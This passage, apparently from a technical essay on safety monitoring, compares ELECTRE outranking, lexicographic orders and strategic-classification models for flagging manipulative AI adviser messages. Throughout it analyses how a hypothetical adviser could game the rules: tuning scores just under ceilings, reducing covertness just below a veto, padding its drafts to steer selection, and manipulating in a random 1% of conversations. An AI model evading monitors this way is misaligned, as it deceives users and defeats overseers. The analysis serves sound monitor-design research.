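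*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) reports a larger comparison of 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each item had several versions, some reworded and one set in a realistic workplace scenario. Higher scores meant safer answers. The average view counts all the versions, while the worst-case view averages only the lowest score for each item.

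Every model scored lower in the worst-case view, by between 15 and 37 points. Some drop was almost inevitable, since a minimum can't exceed the average of the same numbers, so the differences between models are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 35.8, 50.3 and 49.3. By average score, the three look equally safe, although Llama was much easier to push into a bad answer by changing how the request was presented.

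The manipulation results need more caution. When a human rater checked 24 altered manipulation items, only 16 still tested the same harm as the original. A low score on one of the other eight might occur because the question changed rather than because the model is less reliable.

This worst case is taken across versions of each item, not across axes. The dashboard's headline scores for companies match the mean of their four risk categories, so a company can offset a poor manipulation score with good scores elsewhere. xAI and Z.ai have almost identical headline scores, 59.6 and 59.3, but on manipulation xAI scores 41.4 and Z.ai 48.1. If the rule required at least 45 in every category, Z.ai would pass and xAI would fail.

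## Outranking with veto thresholds in the ELECTRE methods

A ceiling treats small and large breaches alike, so with a ceiling of 0.6, a message fails at 0.61 just as it does at 1.0. The ELECTRE methods, a family of procedures from operations research, distinguish between them. A small excess on one axis only weakens the case for clearing the message, while a large excess prevents clearance regardless of the other scores.

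Bernard Roy and his colleagues at SEMA, a French consultancy, devised the first ELECTRE method in the mid-1960s. They were helping firms choose new activities and had run into problems with weighted sums. The name abbreviates the French for "elimination and choice translating reality". ELECTRE I, which Roy published in 1968, picks the best option from a set, and later versions rank or sort options. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) describes ELECTRE Tri, which sorts options into ordered categories and is therefore the natural version for deciding whether to clear or flag a message. ELECTRE Tri uses the same calculations as ELECTRE III, a ranking method.

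In these methods, one option *outranks* another if it is at least as good on a sufficiently important set of criteria (*concordance*) and not unacceptably worse on any (*non-discordance*). ELECTRE Tri compares each option with a *limit profile*, an imaginary option on the border between two categories. In the example below, the profile is a message that scores 0.5 on every axis, and the adviser's message passes if it is at least as innocent as that one.

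### From four scores to one credibility

Let *s*ᵢ be the message's score on axis *i*, *b*ᵢ the profile's score, and *e*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ the excess. Each axis has three thresholds for the excess:

- the indifference threshold *q*ᵢ, up to which the excess doesn't count;
- the preference threshold *p*ᵢ, from which the axis gives no support for clearing the message;
- the veto threshold *v*ᵢ, from which the axis blocks clearance by itself.

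The partial concordance *c*ᵢ measures how far axis *i* supports the claim that the message is at least as innocent as the profile:

*c*ᵢ = 1 if *e*ᵢ ≤ *q*ᵢ

*c*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)/(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) if *q*ᵢ < *e*ᵢ < *p*ᵢ

*c*ᵢ = 0 if *e*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ.

The concordance index is the weighted sum of these, with weights that add up to 1:

*c* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ + *w*₄*c*₄.

The discordance index *d*ᵢ measures how far axis *i* counts against the claim:

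*d*ᵢ = 0 if *e*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ

*d*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/(*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) if *p*ᵢ < *e*ᵢ < *v*ᵢ

*d*ᵢ = 1 if *e*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ.

The credibility σ combines the two:

σ = *c* × ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ)/(1 − *c*), where the product covers only the axes with *d*ᵢ > *c*.

If no axis has *d*ᵢ > *c*, then σ = *c*. So discordance has no effect until it exceeds the overall concordance. Beyond that point it reduces the credibility, and a discordance of 1 reduces it to zero. Finally, the method compares the credibility with a cut level λ:

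clear ⇔ σ ≥ λ.

With thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 and a profile of 0.5, each axis works like this:

| Score on the axis | Partial concordance | Discordance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or less | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 or more | 0 | 1 |

Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019), in *ELECTRE-Score*, stress that the indifference and preference thresholds mainly model imperfect data, not anyone's preferences. If two people rate the covertness of the same message 0.52 and 0.55, the difference may be noise, and an indifference threshold of 0.05 keeps it from affecting the verdict. The veto threshold does express a preference, because it sets how bad a score must be before good scores on other criteria can no longer make up for it.

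Each threshold is in the units of its own criterion. In an example about where to build a hotel, Figueira, Greco and Roy measure costs in thousands of euros and the district's image on a seven-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", without converting either into the other. A company could likewise measure harm in money and covertness in verbal grades.

### The three messages

Take equal weights of 0.25. Message A, the hidden nudge, scores 0.3 on incentive, 0.3 on intent, 0.9 on covertness and 0.1 on harm. Three axes support it fully, so its concordance is 0.75. But its covertness exceeds the profile by 0.4, which is more than the veto threshold of 0.35. The discordance on that axis is therefore 1, and

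σ = 0.75 × (1 − 1)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.

Training has tuned message B to score 0.59 on all four axes, 0.09 above the profile on each. Its partial concordance on each axis is (0.15 − 0.09)/0.10 = 0.6, so its overall concordance is also 0.6. There is no discordance, so σ = 0.6.

Message C, the honest warning, scores 0.7 on both incentive and intent and 0.05 on both covertness and harm. The first two axes give it no support and the other two give it full support, so its concordance is 0.5. Incentive and intent each have a discordance of (0.20 − 0.15)/0.20 = 0.25. This is below the concordance, so it does not reduce σ, which stays at 0.5.

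| Message | Concordance | Highest discordance | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden nudge | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| B, tuned to the ceilings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, honest warning | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

No value of λ clears the honest warning and flags the tuned message, because the tuned message has the higher credibility. If λ is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.6, the method gets both wrong, and its three verdicts match those of plain ceilings at 0.6. Above 0.6 it flags everything. At exactly 0.5 it would clear both messages. *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2021) allows that value, but Figueira and colleagues require λ to be above 0.5, so under their convention the honest warning can never pass.

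Equal weights are part of the problem. With weights of 0.1 on incentive and intent and 0.4 on covertness and harm, C's credibility rises to 0.8, while B stays at 0.6 and A at 0. A cut level of 0.7 then gives the right verdict on all three. But this fix is fragile. If the adviser lowers B's scores from 0.59 to 0.58, B's credibility rises to 0.7 and it passes. A message with 0.8 on incentive and intent and 0.55 on covertness and harm also passes, with a credibility of 0.8, although its mean score of 0.675 is well above B's.

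### Two procedures that can give opposite verdicts

ELECTRE Tri has two sorting procedures. The *pessimistic* one is the rule used so far, which clears a message only if it outranks the profile. The *optimistic* one clears a message unless the profile outranks the message and the message doesn't outrank the profile. Bouyssou and colleagues call these procedures pseudo-conjunctive and pseudo-disjunctive, respectively.

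The pessimistic and optimistic procedures differ when neither option outranks the other, which makes the two options *incomparable*. Message A, the hidden nudge, is an example. It doesn't outrank the profile because it is far too covert. The profile doesn't outrank message A either, because the profile's harm score is 0.5 and message A's is only 0.1, and that gap of 0.4 also exceeds the veto threshold. This second veto favours the adviser, because the optimistic procedure then clears message A at every permitted cut level, even though the company may have added the veto to stop hidden nudges.

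Message C is also incomparable with the profile when λ is above 0.5, so the optimistic procedure clears it. The profile outranks message B with a credibility of 1, and B doesn't outrank the profile at λ = 0.7, so the optimistic procedure flags B. The mean gave the same three verdicts, which are right on B and C but wrong on A.

Ersek Uyanık notes that the pessimistic procedure is by far the more common. It is also clearly the safer of the two for blocking manipulation. With equal weights and λ = 0.7, the pessimistic procedure flags all three messages, while the optimistic one flags only B. A company could use this disagreement by rejecting messages that both procedures flag and sending those that only one flags, here A and C, to a human reviewer.

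### What an adviser can still trade

The veto stops A only because its covertness is extreme. Suppose the adviser makes the nudge slightly less hidden and leaves everything else alone. Under the pessimistic procedure with equal weights, its credibility changes like this:

| Covertness of message A | Discordance | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
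| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With a covertness of 0.80, the nudge passes at any cut level up to 0.75. The three axes on which it does well form a *coalition* with enough weight to pass it, and the discordance on the fourth is slightly too small to change the result. At a cut level of λ = 0.6, the effective limit on covertness is 0.81, far above both the profile's 0.5 and the earlier ceiling of 0.6.

ELECTRE III therefore rules out compensation only past the veto threshold, so calling it simply non-compensatory is misleading. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (Del Vasto-Terrientes, 2025) describes it as a model in which strong performance on one criterion cannot compensate for poor performance on another. In the paper's own synthetic test, options score from 0 to 100 on six criteria, with higher scores better. One criterion has a weight of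 0.2, a preference threshold of 10 points and a veto threshold of 25. An option that is 20 points worse on this criterion, and no worse on the other five, has a discordance of 0.67 and a concordance of 0.8. Because the discordance does not exceed the concordance, the option's credibility is still 0.8.

Scores can trade off in another way in the narrow band between the indifference and preference thresholds, where support falls linearly and the method is a weighted sum. Bouyssou and colleagues call the concordance index "locally compensatory" for this reason. For example, if two of message B's scores fell to 0.56 and the other two rose to 0.62, its credibility would stay at 0.6.

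An excess below the indifference threshold does not reduce credibility. A message with 0.55 on every axis has a credibility of 1, the same as a message with 0 on every axis. This makes sense if the excess is measurement error, which would raise scores on some axes and lower them on others, but much less sense if an adviser has learned to use the whole allowance on every axis at once.

In one example, Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot score options on three criteria in half-point steps up to 10, and sort them with a variant of ELECTRE Tri that has two limit profiles. They show that an option is acceptable exactly when it meets at least one of twelve sets of minimum scores, each covering all three criteria. When they remove the sloping part of the concordance index and adjust the veto, only six sets remain.

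The same is true of the manipulation example. At λ = 0.6 with equal weights, one set of ceilings allows 0.81 on any one axis and 0.55 on the rest. Another allows 0.77 on one axis, 0.61 on a second and 0.55 on the other two. A third allows 0.59 on all four. Under ELECTRE the adviser can pass by staying within any of these sets, whereas a rule with a separate ceiling for each axis has only one set.

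### When the method becomes an any-breach rule

Ersek Uyanık cites a result by Roy and Denis Bouyssou that the pessimistic procedure behaves more like a rule that requires every standard to be met when the veto thresholds are close to the preference thresholds and the cut level is close to 1.

Credibility cannot exceed concordance, and concordance equals 1 only if every axis gives full support. At λ = 1, a message therefore passes only if it scores 0.55 or less on every axis. This is the any-breach rule with ceilings of 0.55, and the vetoes no longer have any effect. Widening the indifference threshold to 0.1 restores the ceilings of 0.6.

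An any-breach rule does not always require a cut level of 1. If the indifference and preference thresholds coincide, each axis gives either full support or none. With four equal weights, a single failure then lowers the concordance to 0.75, so any λ above 0.75 is enough. With the sloping band in place, λ = 0.8 still allows a message to score 0.63 on one axis if the other three are at 0.55 or below.

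If the veto thresholds are lowered to the preference thresholds while λ stays at 0.6, any score above 0.65 blocks clearance, so the nudge that got through at 0.80 no longer does. Below 0.65, the concordance index still limits how much excess a message can accumulate across the axes. The rule is then nearly equivalent to a ceiling on each axis plus a cap on the total. Message B still clears, because its credibility of 0.6 never depended on the veto.

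So the stricter settings do not solve the original problem, because at λ = 1 the method catches A and B but also flags the honest warning.

### Setting twenty-one numbers

A plain ceilings rule for four axes needs four numbers. ELECTRE Tri has 3*n* + *nk* + 1 parameters for *n* axes and *k* categories, by Ersek Uyanık's count. With four axes and the two categories "clear" and "flag", that makes 21: four weights, four profile scores, twelve thresholds and the cut level. A third category, such as "send to a reviewer", raises the total to 25, or to 37 if each profile has its own thresholds.

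Some of these numbers are redundant. The weights have to add up to 1, so the fourth follows from the other three. Under the pessimistic procedure, a designer can also shift the profile so that the indifference threshold becomes 0. A profile of 0.55 with thresholds of 0, 0.10 and 0.30 gives the same verdicts as the profile and thresholds used here. The designer still has to choose 16 numbers.

Ersek Uyanık considers it bad practice to choose the weights by asking the people responsible how important each axis is, because the meaning of a weight depends on the method. In a weighted sum, a weight helps determine how much harm makes up for a given amount of covertness. In ELECTRE, it is the voting power of an axis within a coalition. An engineer who says that covertness is "twice as important" as harm probably has neither meaning in mind. In one well-known alternative, people arrange cards to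 show the relative importance of the criteria, though later researchers have questioned how robust the resulting weights are.

In the thesis, Ersek Uyanık recommends asking about concrete cases instead, since people find it much easier to say which category an option belongs in than to choose a threshold. But as of 2023, Ersek Uyanık knew of no rigorous method for obtaining all of ELECTRE Tri's parameters by direct questioning, probably because there are so many parameters and the credibility formula is so complicated.

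The alternative is to collect examples that people have already sorted and have a computer search for parameters that reproduce those judgments. The search is hard because the equations are non-linear. The first algorithm of this kind could handle only small problems and left out the vetoes. Sometimes no set of parameters fits the examples, but more often far too many sets do.

The three example messages are too few to determine the cut level. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, cut levels of 0.7 and 0.8 both give the right verdict on A, B and C. But a new message that scores 0.58 on every axis has a credibility of 0.7, so it passes at the first level and fails at the second. One response is to keep every model that fits the examples and accept a verdict only when all of them give it. If the models give different verdicts on a message, a person would then need to judge it, and that judgement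 would also narrow the set of models.

Ersek Uyanık's own work concerns a simpler relative, the *non-compensatory sorting model*. The basic form has two categories and no vetoes. Each axis has a line between good and bad scores, and an option belongs in the better category if it is good on a *sufficient coalition* of axes. The designer has to find the lines and decide which coalitions are sufficient. There are 168 possible sets of sufficient coalitions for four axes and more than 2.4 trillion for seven, so the thesis develops ways of asking as few questions as possible.

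With four axes this looks manageable, and a company could answer the questions. For example, should a message pass if it is good on covertness and harm but bad on incentive and intent? If so, covertness and harm form a sufficient coalition. If, in addition, no coalition is sufficient without both of them, the rule reduces to ceilings on those two axes. With both ceilings at 0.55, the rule flags A and B and clears C. As before, the drawback is that deliberate manipulation passes if it stays under both ceilings.

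None of these works applies ELECTRE to manipulation verdicts. Their examples include cars, hotels and beer ratings, and *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses* (2020) uses the method to compare new uses for a historic building. These options don't change in response to being evaluated, so even a long record of success with them would be little evidence of how well the method would judge an adviser that changes its behavior to pass.

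### In what sense the method is non-compensatory

Fishburn's definition, under which the sizes of the differences play no part, makes it possible to be precise about this. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the set of attributes on which *x* is better than *y*. A preference is non-compensatory if, whenever

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*z*, *w*) and *P*(*y*, *x*) = *P*(*w*, *z*),

*x* is preferred to *y* exactly when *z* is preferred to *w*.

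ELECTRE III and ELECTRE Tri fail this test. Whether message A scores 0.9 or 0.8 on covertness, it is better than the profile on the same three axes and worse on the fourth, yet its credibility is 0 at 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.8. The sloping band fails in the same way, since scores of 0.56 and 0.64 are both worse than the profile's but give different amounts of support.

Without the band and the vetoes, the rule is much closer to Fishburn's idea, in which the result depends only on which axes pass. But a company worried about manipulation may not want such a rule. If good scores on any three axes are enough, the rule clears the hidden nudge even at a covertness of 1.0. Fishburn points out that his definition still "allows compensatory effects", since one attribute may outweigh each of two others separately and still lose to the two together. The veto is the only part of ELECTRE that stops message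 A at moderate cut levels, but it is also one of the parts that break the formal definition of non-compensation.

Researchers have also studied which properties a set of decisions must have for one of these methods to reproduce it. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008), methods like ELECTRE I are distinctive mainly because they distinguish very crudely between different sizes of preference difference on each attribute. In the simple version with a veto, the verdict depends only on whether each score is good enough, bad, or bad enough to block. A weighted sum responds to every small change, so it permits trade-offs of every size. On this view, outranking methods are less compensatory because they recognize fewer differences that could be traded. Researchers have worked out the required properties fairly completely for the non-compensatory sorting model, which Bouyssou and colleagues note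 is close but not identical to ELECTRE Tri.

Crude distinctions have a price when the task is to rank messages and not just to clear or flag them. *A consolidated approach to the axiomatization of outranking relations*, a survey of this work, notes that outranking spares the user a detailed analysis of trade-offs but may produce preferences that are incomplete or go round in circles. Suppose three messages have these scores on three equally weighted axes:

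| Message | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the message with lower scores on most axes wins, D beats E, E beats F, and F beats D. ELECTRE Tri avoids this cycle because it compares each message only with a fixed profile. All three messages pass, so an overseer can't use it to find out which is the least manipulative.

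A rule can avoid such circles without putting one axis first. For example, a rule that prefers one message to another only if it is better on at least one axis and worse on none never goes round in circles, but it leaves D, E and F unranked. Fishburn proved, however, that if a non-compensatory preference puts all the options into a single consistent ranking, with ties allowed, and each attribute has at least three levels, each better than the next, then the ranking must be lexicographic, which means that the most important attribute decides and the others matter only when it is tied.

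## Lexicographic orders, in which one axis always decides first

A dictionary lists "azure" before "bad" because A comes before B, and the later letters make no difference. A *lexicographic order* ranks messages in the same way, one axis at a time. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a formal definition. For suspicion scores, it makes message *x* more suspect than message *y* if, at some position *k* in the order,

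*x*₁ = *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ₋₁ = *y*ₖ₋₁ and *x*ₖ > *y*ₖ.

No score on a later axis can make up for a worse score on an earlier one, so a lexicographic order meets even Fishburn's strict definition of non-compensation.

If covertness decides first, the messages rank from most to least suspect as A (the hidden nudge, 0.9), B (the tuned message, 0.59) and C (the honest warning, 0.05). If harm decides first, the order is B (0.59), A (0.1), C (0.05). The honest warning comes last in both orders, whereas ceilings of 0.6 flagged it.

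Even the least suspect of three messages may be manipulative, so the company needs a cutoff as well as a ranking. It could choose a reference message and flag everything that ranks as more suspect. If covertness comes first and the reference scores 0.5 on it, the rule flags A and B and clears C, all correctly. But unless a message scores exactly 0.5, the rule is just a ceiling on covertness, and the other three scores have no effect. It is also weaker than a series of checks in which a message has to pass every one.

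### The axes below the first

In a new message D, unrelated to the D in the earlier three-message cycle, the adviser pushes the engineer hard to delete the backups, which would be disastrous. Small print at the bottom discloses that the adviser earns reward if she agrees and that it wrote the message to persuade her. The message scores 0.9 each on incentive, intent and harm, but the disclosure lowers its covertness to 0.04, whether or not she reads the small print.

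If covertness comes first, D ranks as less suspect than C, the honest warning, because D scores 0.04 on covertness and C scores 0.05. No threshold can then flag D without also flagging C. If harm comes first, D ranks as the most suspect, but A ranks just above C, and a threshold of 0.5 on harm fails to flag the hidden nudge.

The adviser therefore has to work on only one axis. In the earlier example, it would lose 5 to 20 percentage points of agreement by doing so, depending on which axis came first, compared with 50 under the any-breach rule. A designer who uses a lexicographic rule should at least put a hard-to-fake axis first.

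Some experimental evidence suggests that lower-priority objectives do worse. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained a language model on mathematics with five objectives in strict order: a correct answer, correct reasoning, verification, efficiency and conciseness. They first trained four specialist models. The main model then wrote answers, and the first objective that an answer failed determined which specialist corrected it. The method also removed parts of a correction that worked against higher-priority specialists.

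The main model kept 91% of the best specialist's improvement in accuracy and 89% of the improvement in reasoning correctness. It scored slightly below its starting model on verification and efficiency, although the drop in efficiency was within the margin of error. It kept 28% of the improvement in conciseness, which came last in the order, so an axis with low priority can still improve. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict routing "can starve later experts".

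Weighted sums had the opposite problem. When the researchers trained a model on an equally weighted combination of correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness, its average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 56%. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each of the other objectives raised accuracy to 70%.

The two approaches also used different training methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priority order. A closer test assigned specialists to answers at random. Accuracy then fell below the starting model's, while assignment by priority kept 54% of the improvement even without the step that removes conflicting corrections. But random assignment also ignores what is wrong with each answer, and the researchers trained each four-specialist version only once. The experiment also didn't reward the model for doing badly on the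 lower objectives. An adviser that gains from harmful influence would have a reason to do badly on them, and its scores on the lower axes would probably get much worse.

### Fine scores and coarse scores

The lower axes matter only when messages tie on the higher ones, which almost never happens with finely measured scores. If covertness scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two messages tie about 1% of the time with two decimal places and about 0.1% with three. A company that ranks four axes might therefore end up using only the first.

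Measurement error on that axis then decides many of the close cases. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Messages C and D really differ by 0.01 in covertness, so their measured scores would put them in the wrong order about 44% of the time. The large difference in harm between them has no effect on that order.

Coarser scores create more ties. If the company grades covertness as low (below 0.2), medium or high, C and D are both low, so harm decides and D correctly ranks as more suspect. But the adviser can then make a message more covert, up to just under 0.2, without changing its grade. A message with 0.19 on covertness and 0.04 on harm ranks as less suspect than C, which has 0.05 on both. Measurement error also still matters near the cutoffs, since 0.19 and 0.21 get different grades.

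### When small differences don't count

Another repair is to ignore any difference below a fixed tolerance. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) gives the example of a house buyer who puts price first. Hardly anyone would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this kind of rule, the *lexicographic semiorder*, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). An employer who cares most about intelligence might pick the applicant with the higher IQ only if the gap is more than three points, and otherwise pick the more experienced one. Tversky thought the rule especially appealing when scores on the first dimension are unreliable. To judge manipulation, the company would compare covertness first, then harm if the covertness scores differ by no more than, say, 0.10. This rule correctly ranks D above C.

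Unfortunately, the rule can go round in circles. Take three more messages:

| Message | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.26 | 0.2 |

P and Q differ by only 0.08 in covertness, so harm decides, and Q is less suspect than P. Q and R also differ by 0.08, so harm decides again, and R is less suspect than Q. But P and R differ by 0.16, which exceeds the tolerance, so covertness decides. This makes P less suspect than R, so none of the three is the least suspect.

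This could matter if the company keeps revising a standard message and adopts each new version that ranks as less suspect than the current one. The company would move from P to Q to R, and covertness would rise from 0.10 to 0.26 without deciding either comparison. It would then return to P and start again.

Comparing every message with a fixed reference, as ELECTRE Tri does, avoids the endless loop but not the inconsistency. With Q as the reference, the company flags P and clears R, even though R ranks as more suspect than P when the two are compared directly.

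Manzini and Mariotti instead eliminate options one axis at a time. The first round keeps every message within 0.10 of the lowest covertness score, which removes R. The second round compares P and Q on harm and keeps Q. This always gives an answer here, but the answer depends on which messages are in the set. If the adviser submits only Q and R, the procedure selects R. Adding P, which isn't selected, changes the selection to Q. An adviser that writes its own list of drafts could include one just to get another selected.

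Circles can also arise without strict priorities. Tversky considered rules that compare two options axis by axis, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. He proved that, with three or more axes, such a rule avoids circles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in (possibly rescaled) scores, which makes the rule a weighted sum. So a designer who discounts small differences on even one axis risks circles, even if the rule otherwise allows trade-offs.

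People can make these circular choices too. In one of Tversky's experiments, eight students repeatedly chose between gambles in which the odds improved slightly as the prize fell. They tended to take the bigger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart, and six of the eight made circular choices. In a second experiment, in which people chose between college applicants, none of the participants realized that their choices were inconsistent. But Tversky had selected people who showed the pattern in a preliminary session, so the results don't show that it is common. Birnbaum (2010) reports four later studies in which very few people made the circular choices predicted by a variant of the rule, and most combined the attributes. Human overseers would therefore probably make trade-offs if left to their own judgement, and circular choices are mainly a danger when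 software applies the rule.

### Reproducing the order with weights

Training usually needs a single number to maximize, so designers often try to express a priority order with weights. This works if every score is a whole number within fixed limits. With grades from 0 to 9 on four axes, weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 turn the grades into a four-digit number, and comparing two such numbers means comparing their digits from the left.

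For grades from 0 to *m*, the weights (*m* + 1)³, (*m* + 1)², *m* + 1 and 1 are enough. The three lower axes can then contribute at most

*m*(*m* + 1)² + *m*(*m* + 1) + *m* = (*m* + 1)³ − 1,

which is less than one step on the top axis. If scores come in hundredths, *m* is 100 and the top weight is 1,030,301.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) calls its reward for generating scientific ideas lexicographic, but the formula can score an idea higher for meeting fewer primary items. The reward uses a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. It counts only the primary items once an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. If each item is worth 0 or 1, an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items earns 7. Meeting a fourth primary item cuts the reward to 4, and meeting all five raises it only to 5. As written, the formula gives a model an incentive to stop at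 three. Weighting each primary item 5 and each secondary item 1 would fix this, because one primary item would then outweigh all the secondary ones.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weights to make an AI system *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The system's objective is the weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority: deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and ordinary task reward. With weights α₁ to α₅ and a task reward between −*B* and *B*, one of the conditions is

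α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅.

The truthfulness term is +1 if everything the system says is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie loses 2α₃. The low-impact term ranges from −1 to 0, so it can gain at most α₄, and the task reward can gain at most 2*B*α₅. The condition makes the loss from lying greater than these two gains combined. If *B* = 1 and the three weights are 1.1, 1 and 0.1, a lie loses 2.2 and gains at most 1.2. Nayebi proves that, given this and similar conditions on the other weights, the best policy in a one-round game is to wait for the human's decision, leave the off switch working and say only true things.

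This is a guarantee against lies, but it does less about manipulation, because the theorem protects only what the terms measure. A true statement chosen to mislead, like the one in message B, gets the full +1 for truthfulness.

The argument also depends on the sudden jump between −1 and +1. Nayebi shows that when a system has to learn the terms from data, the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objective and in the system's planning. Larger gaps between the weights reduce this bound, but multiplying every weight by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies the errors by ten.

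If covertness can take any value from 0 to 1, differences in covertness can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weight makes all of them decisive. A weight of 1,000 makes a difference of 0.01 decisive but not one of 0.0001. In fact, no formula can represent the order with a single number. If a formula *U*(covertness, harm) did, *U*(*x*, 1) would be greater than *U*(*x*, 0) for each level of covertness *x*, leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different levels of covertness couldn't overlap, because any increase in covertness outweighs any change in harm. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that lies in no other gap, which would require at least as many fractions as levels of covertness. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

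### When any risk of a breach comes first

Shakerinava and colleagues keep the two numbers separate. They study *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which each action affects what happens next. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every completely safe one. Here, that outcome could be the adviser manipulating the engineer.

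Let α and β be the probabilities that two options are safe, and let *p* and *q* describe what happens if they are. Under the axiom and most of the usual assumptions of expected utility theory,

(α, *p*) is at least as good as (β, *q*) if and only if either α > β, or α = β and *p* is at least as good as *q*.

Suppose one message has a 1% chance of manipulating the engineer and another has a 2% chance. One of the usual assumptions, *independence*, lets us remove whatever the two options have in common, here a 1% chance of manipulation. That leaves a choice between complete safety and a 1 in 99 chance of manipulation, and complete safety is better under the axiom. We have to drop *continuity*, roughly the assumption that a small enough risk of something terrible can be worth taking for a better result.

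In practice, the probability of a breach is never exactly zero, and two estimates of it are almost never equal, so the usefulness of a message almost never affects the ranking. If message C has an estimated 0.3% chance of misleading the engineer and a vague notice about "possible storage issues" has a 0.2% chance, the vague notice ranks higher, even though the backup has failed and she needs to stop the update tonight. Sending nothing ranks above both unless the estimate also covers misleading omissions.

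A cap on the probability of a breach would let usefulness count again among messages below the cap. But Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy under a cap on an average may have to act at random. If the cap is 1%, an adviser that gains from manipulation might do best by manipulating the engineer in a random 1% of conversations. A lexicographic order has no such allowance. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with a lexicographic order, in finite problems with discounted rewards, some fixed policy without randomness is best from every starting point.

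They also acknowledge that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when nobody would trade one goal for another, which may be uncommon. The engineer would probably make such a trade. If she would accept a 0.1 percentage point higher risk of being misled in order to hear that her backup has failed, a strict priority order doesn't represent what she wants.

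## How an optimizing adviser responds to known thresholds

So far, messages A, B and C have mostly had fixed scores, but an adviser that knows the rule can rewrite a message until it passes. *Strategic classification* is the study of this problem. It uses a game with two moves, which economists call a Stackelberg game. A decision-maker commits to a rule, and then the people it applies to spend effort or money changing their features to get the result they want. Recent papers such as *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) still use this model.

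*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) gives the usual formula for the second move. Someone with features *x* picks the new features *x*′ that maximize

γ*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f*(*x*′) is 1 if the new features pass and 0 if they don't, γ is the value of passing, and *c* is the cost of the change. People therefore change nothing if passing would cost more than γ, and otherwise make the cheapest change that passes. For the adviser, *x* is the set of scores its message would get if nobody checked it, and the cost is mostly lost influence over the engineer.

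This literature calls any such change "manipulation", so "gaming" is a safer word here. Some changes are real improvements, and *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes changes to features that cause someone to be qualified from changes to features that don't. An adviser that unticks the pre-ticked box improves its message. Adding a disclosure the engineer will never read probably raises the adviser's score without improving the message.

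### The cheapest way to pass

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, study a firm that screens job candidates with several tests. Each test is linear, so a candidate with features *x* passes test *i* if

*w*ᵢ · *x* ≥ *b*ᵢ,

meaning that a weighted sum of her features reaches a minimum. She is qualified if her original features pass every test. She knows all the tests and can change her features at a cost equal to the distance she moves them, but this doesn't make her any better at the job.

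If the firm applies all the tests at once, she moves to the nearest point that passes them all, because going further gains her nothing. With two tests and two features, that point is either the nearest point on one test's boundary, if it also passes the other test, or the corner where the two boundaries meet.

Ceilings are tests of this kind. With ceilings of 0.6, the cheapest passing version of a message with scores *s*ᵢ has the scores

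*z*ᵢ = min(*s*ᵢ, 0.6).

The adviser only has to reduce the covertness of Message A, the hidden nudge, from 0.9 to 0.6. It moves a message that scores 0.9 on every axis to 0.6 on every axis, the far corner of the box. Settling just inside each threshold in this way is *edge gaming*. Message B's scores of 0.59 are what we would expect if the adviser also left a little room for scoring errors.

The model may understate the problem, because passing is the only goal it includes. An adviser that gains from influence may also have a reason to raise its low scores. If its influence grows with every score, the best message under the ceilings scores 0.6 on all four axes, whatever the original scores were. The adviser would then make Message A slightly less covert but add some time pressure and a misleading fact. A cap on the mean would rule out scoring 0.6 on every axis, but the adviser would probably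 choose a message with a mean right at the cap instead.

### Checks that come one after another

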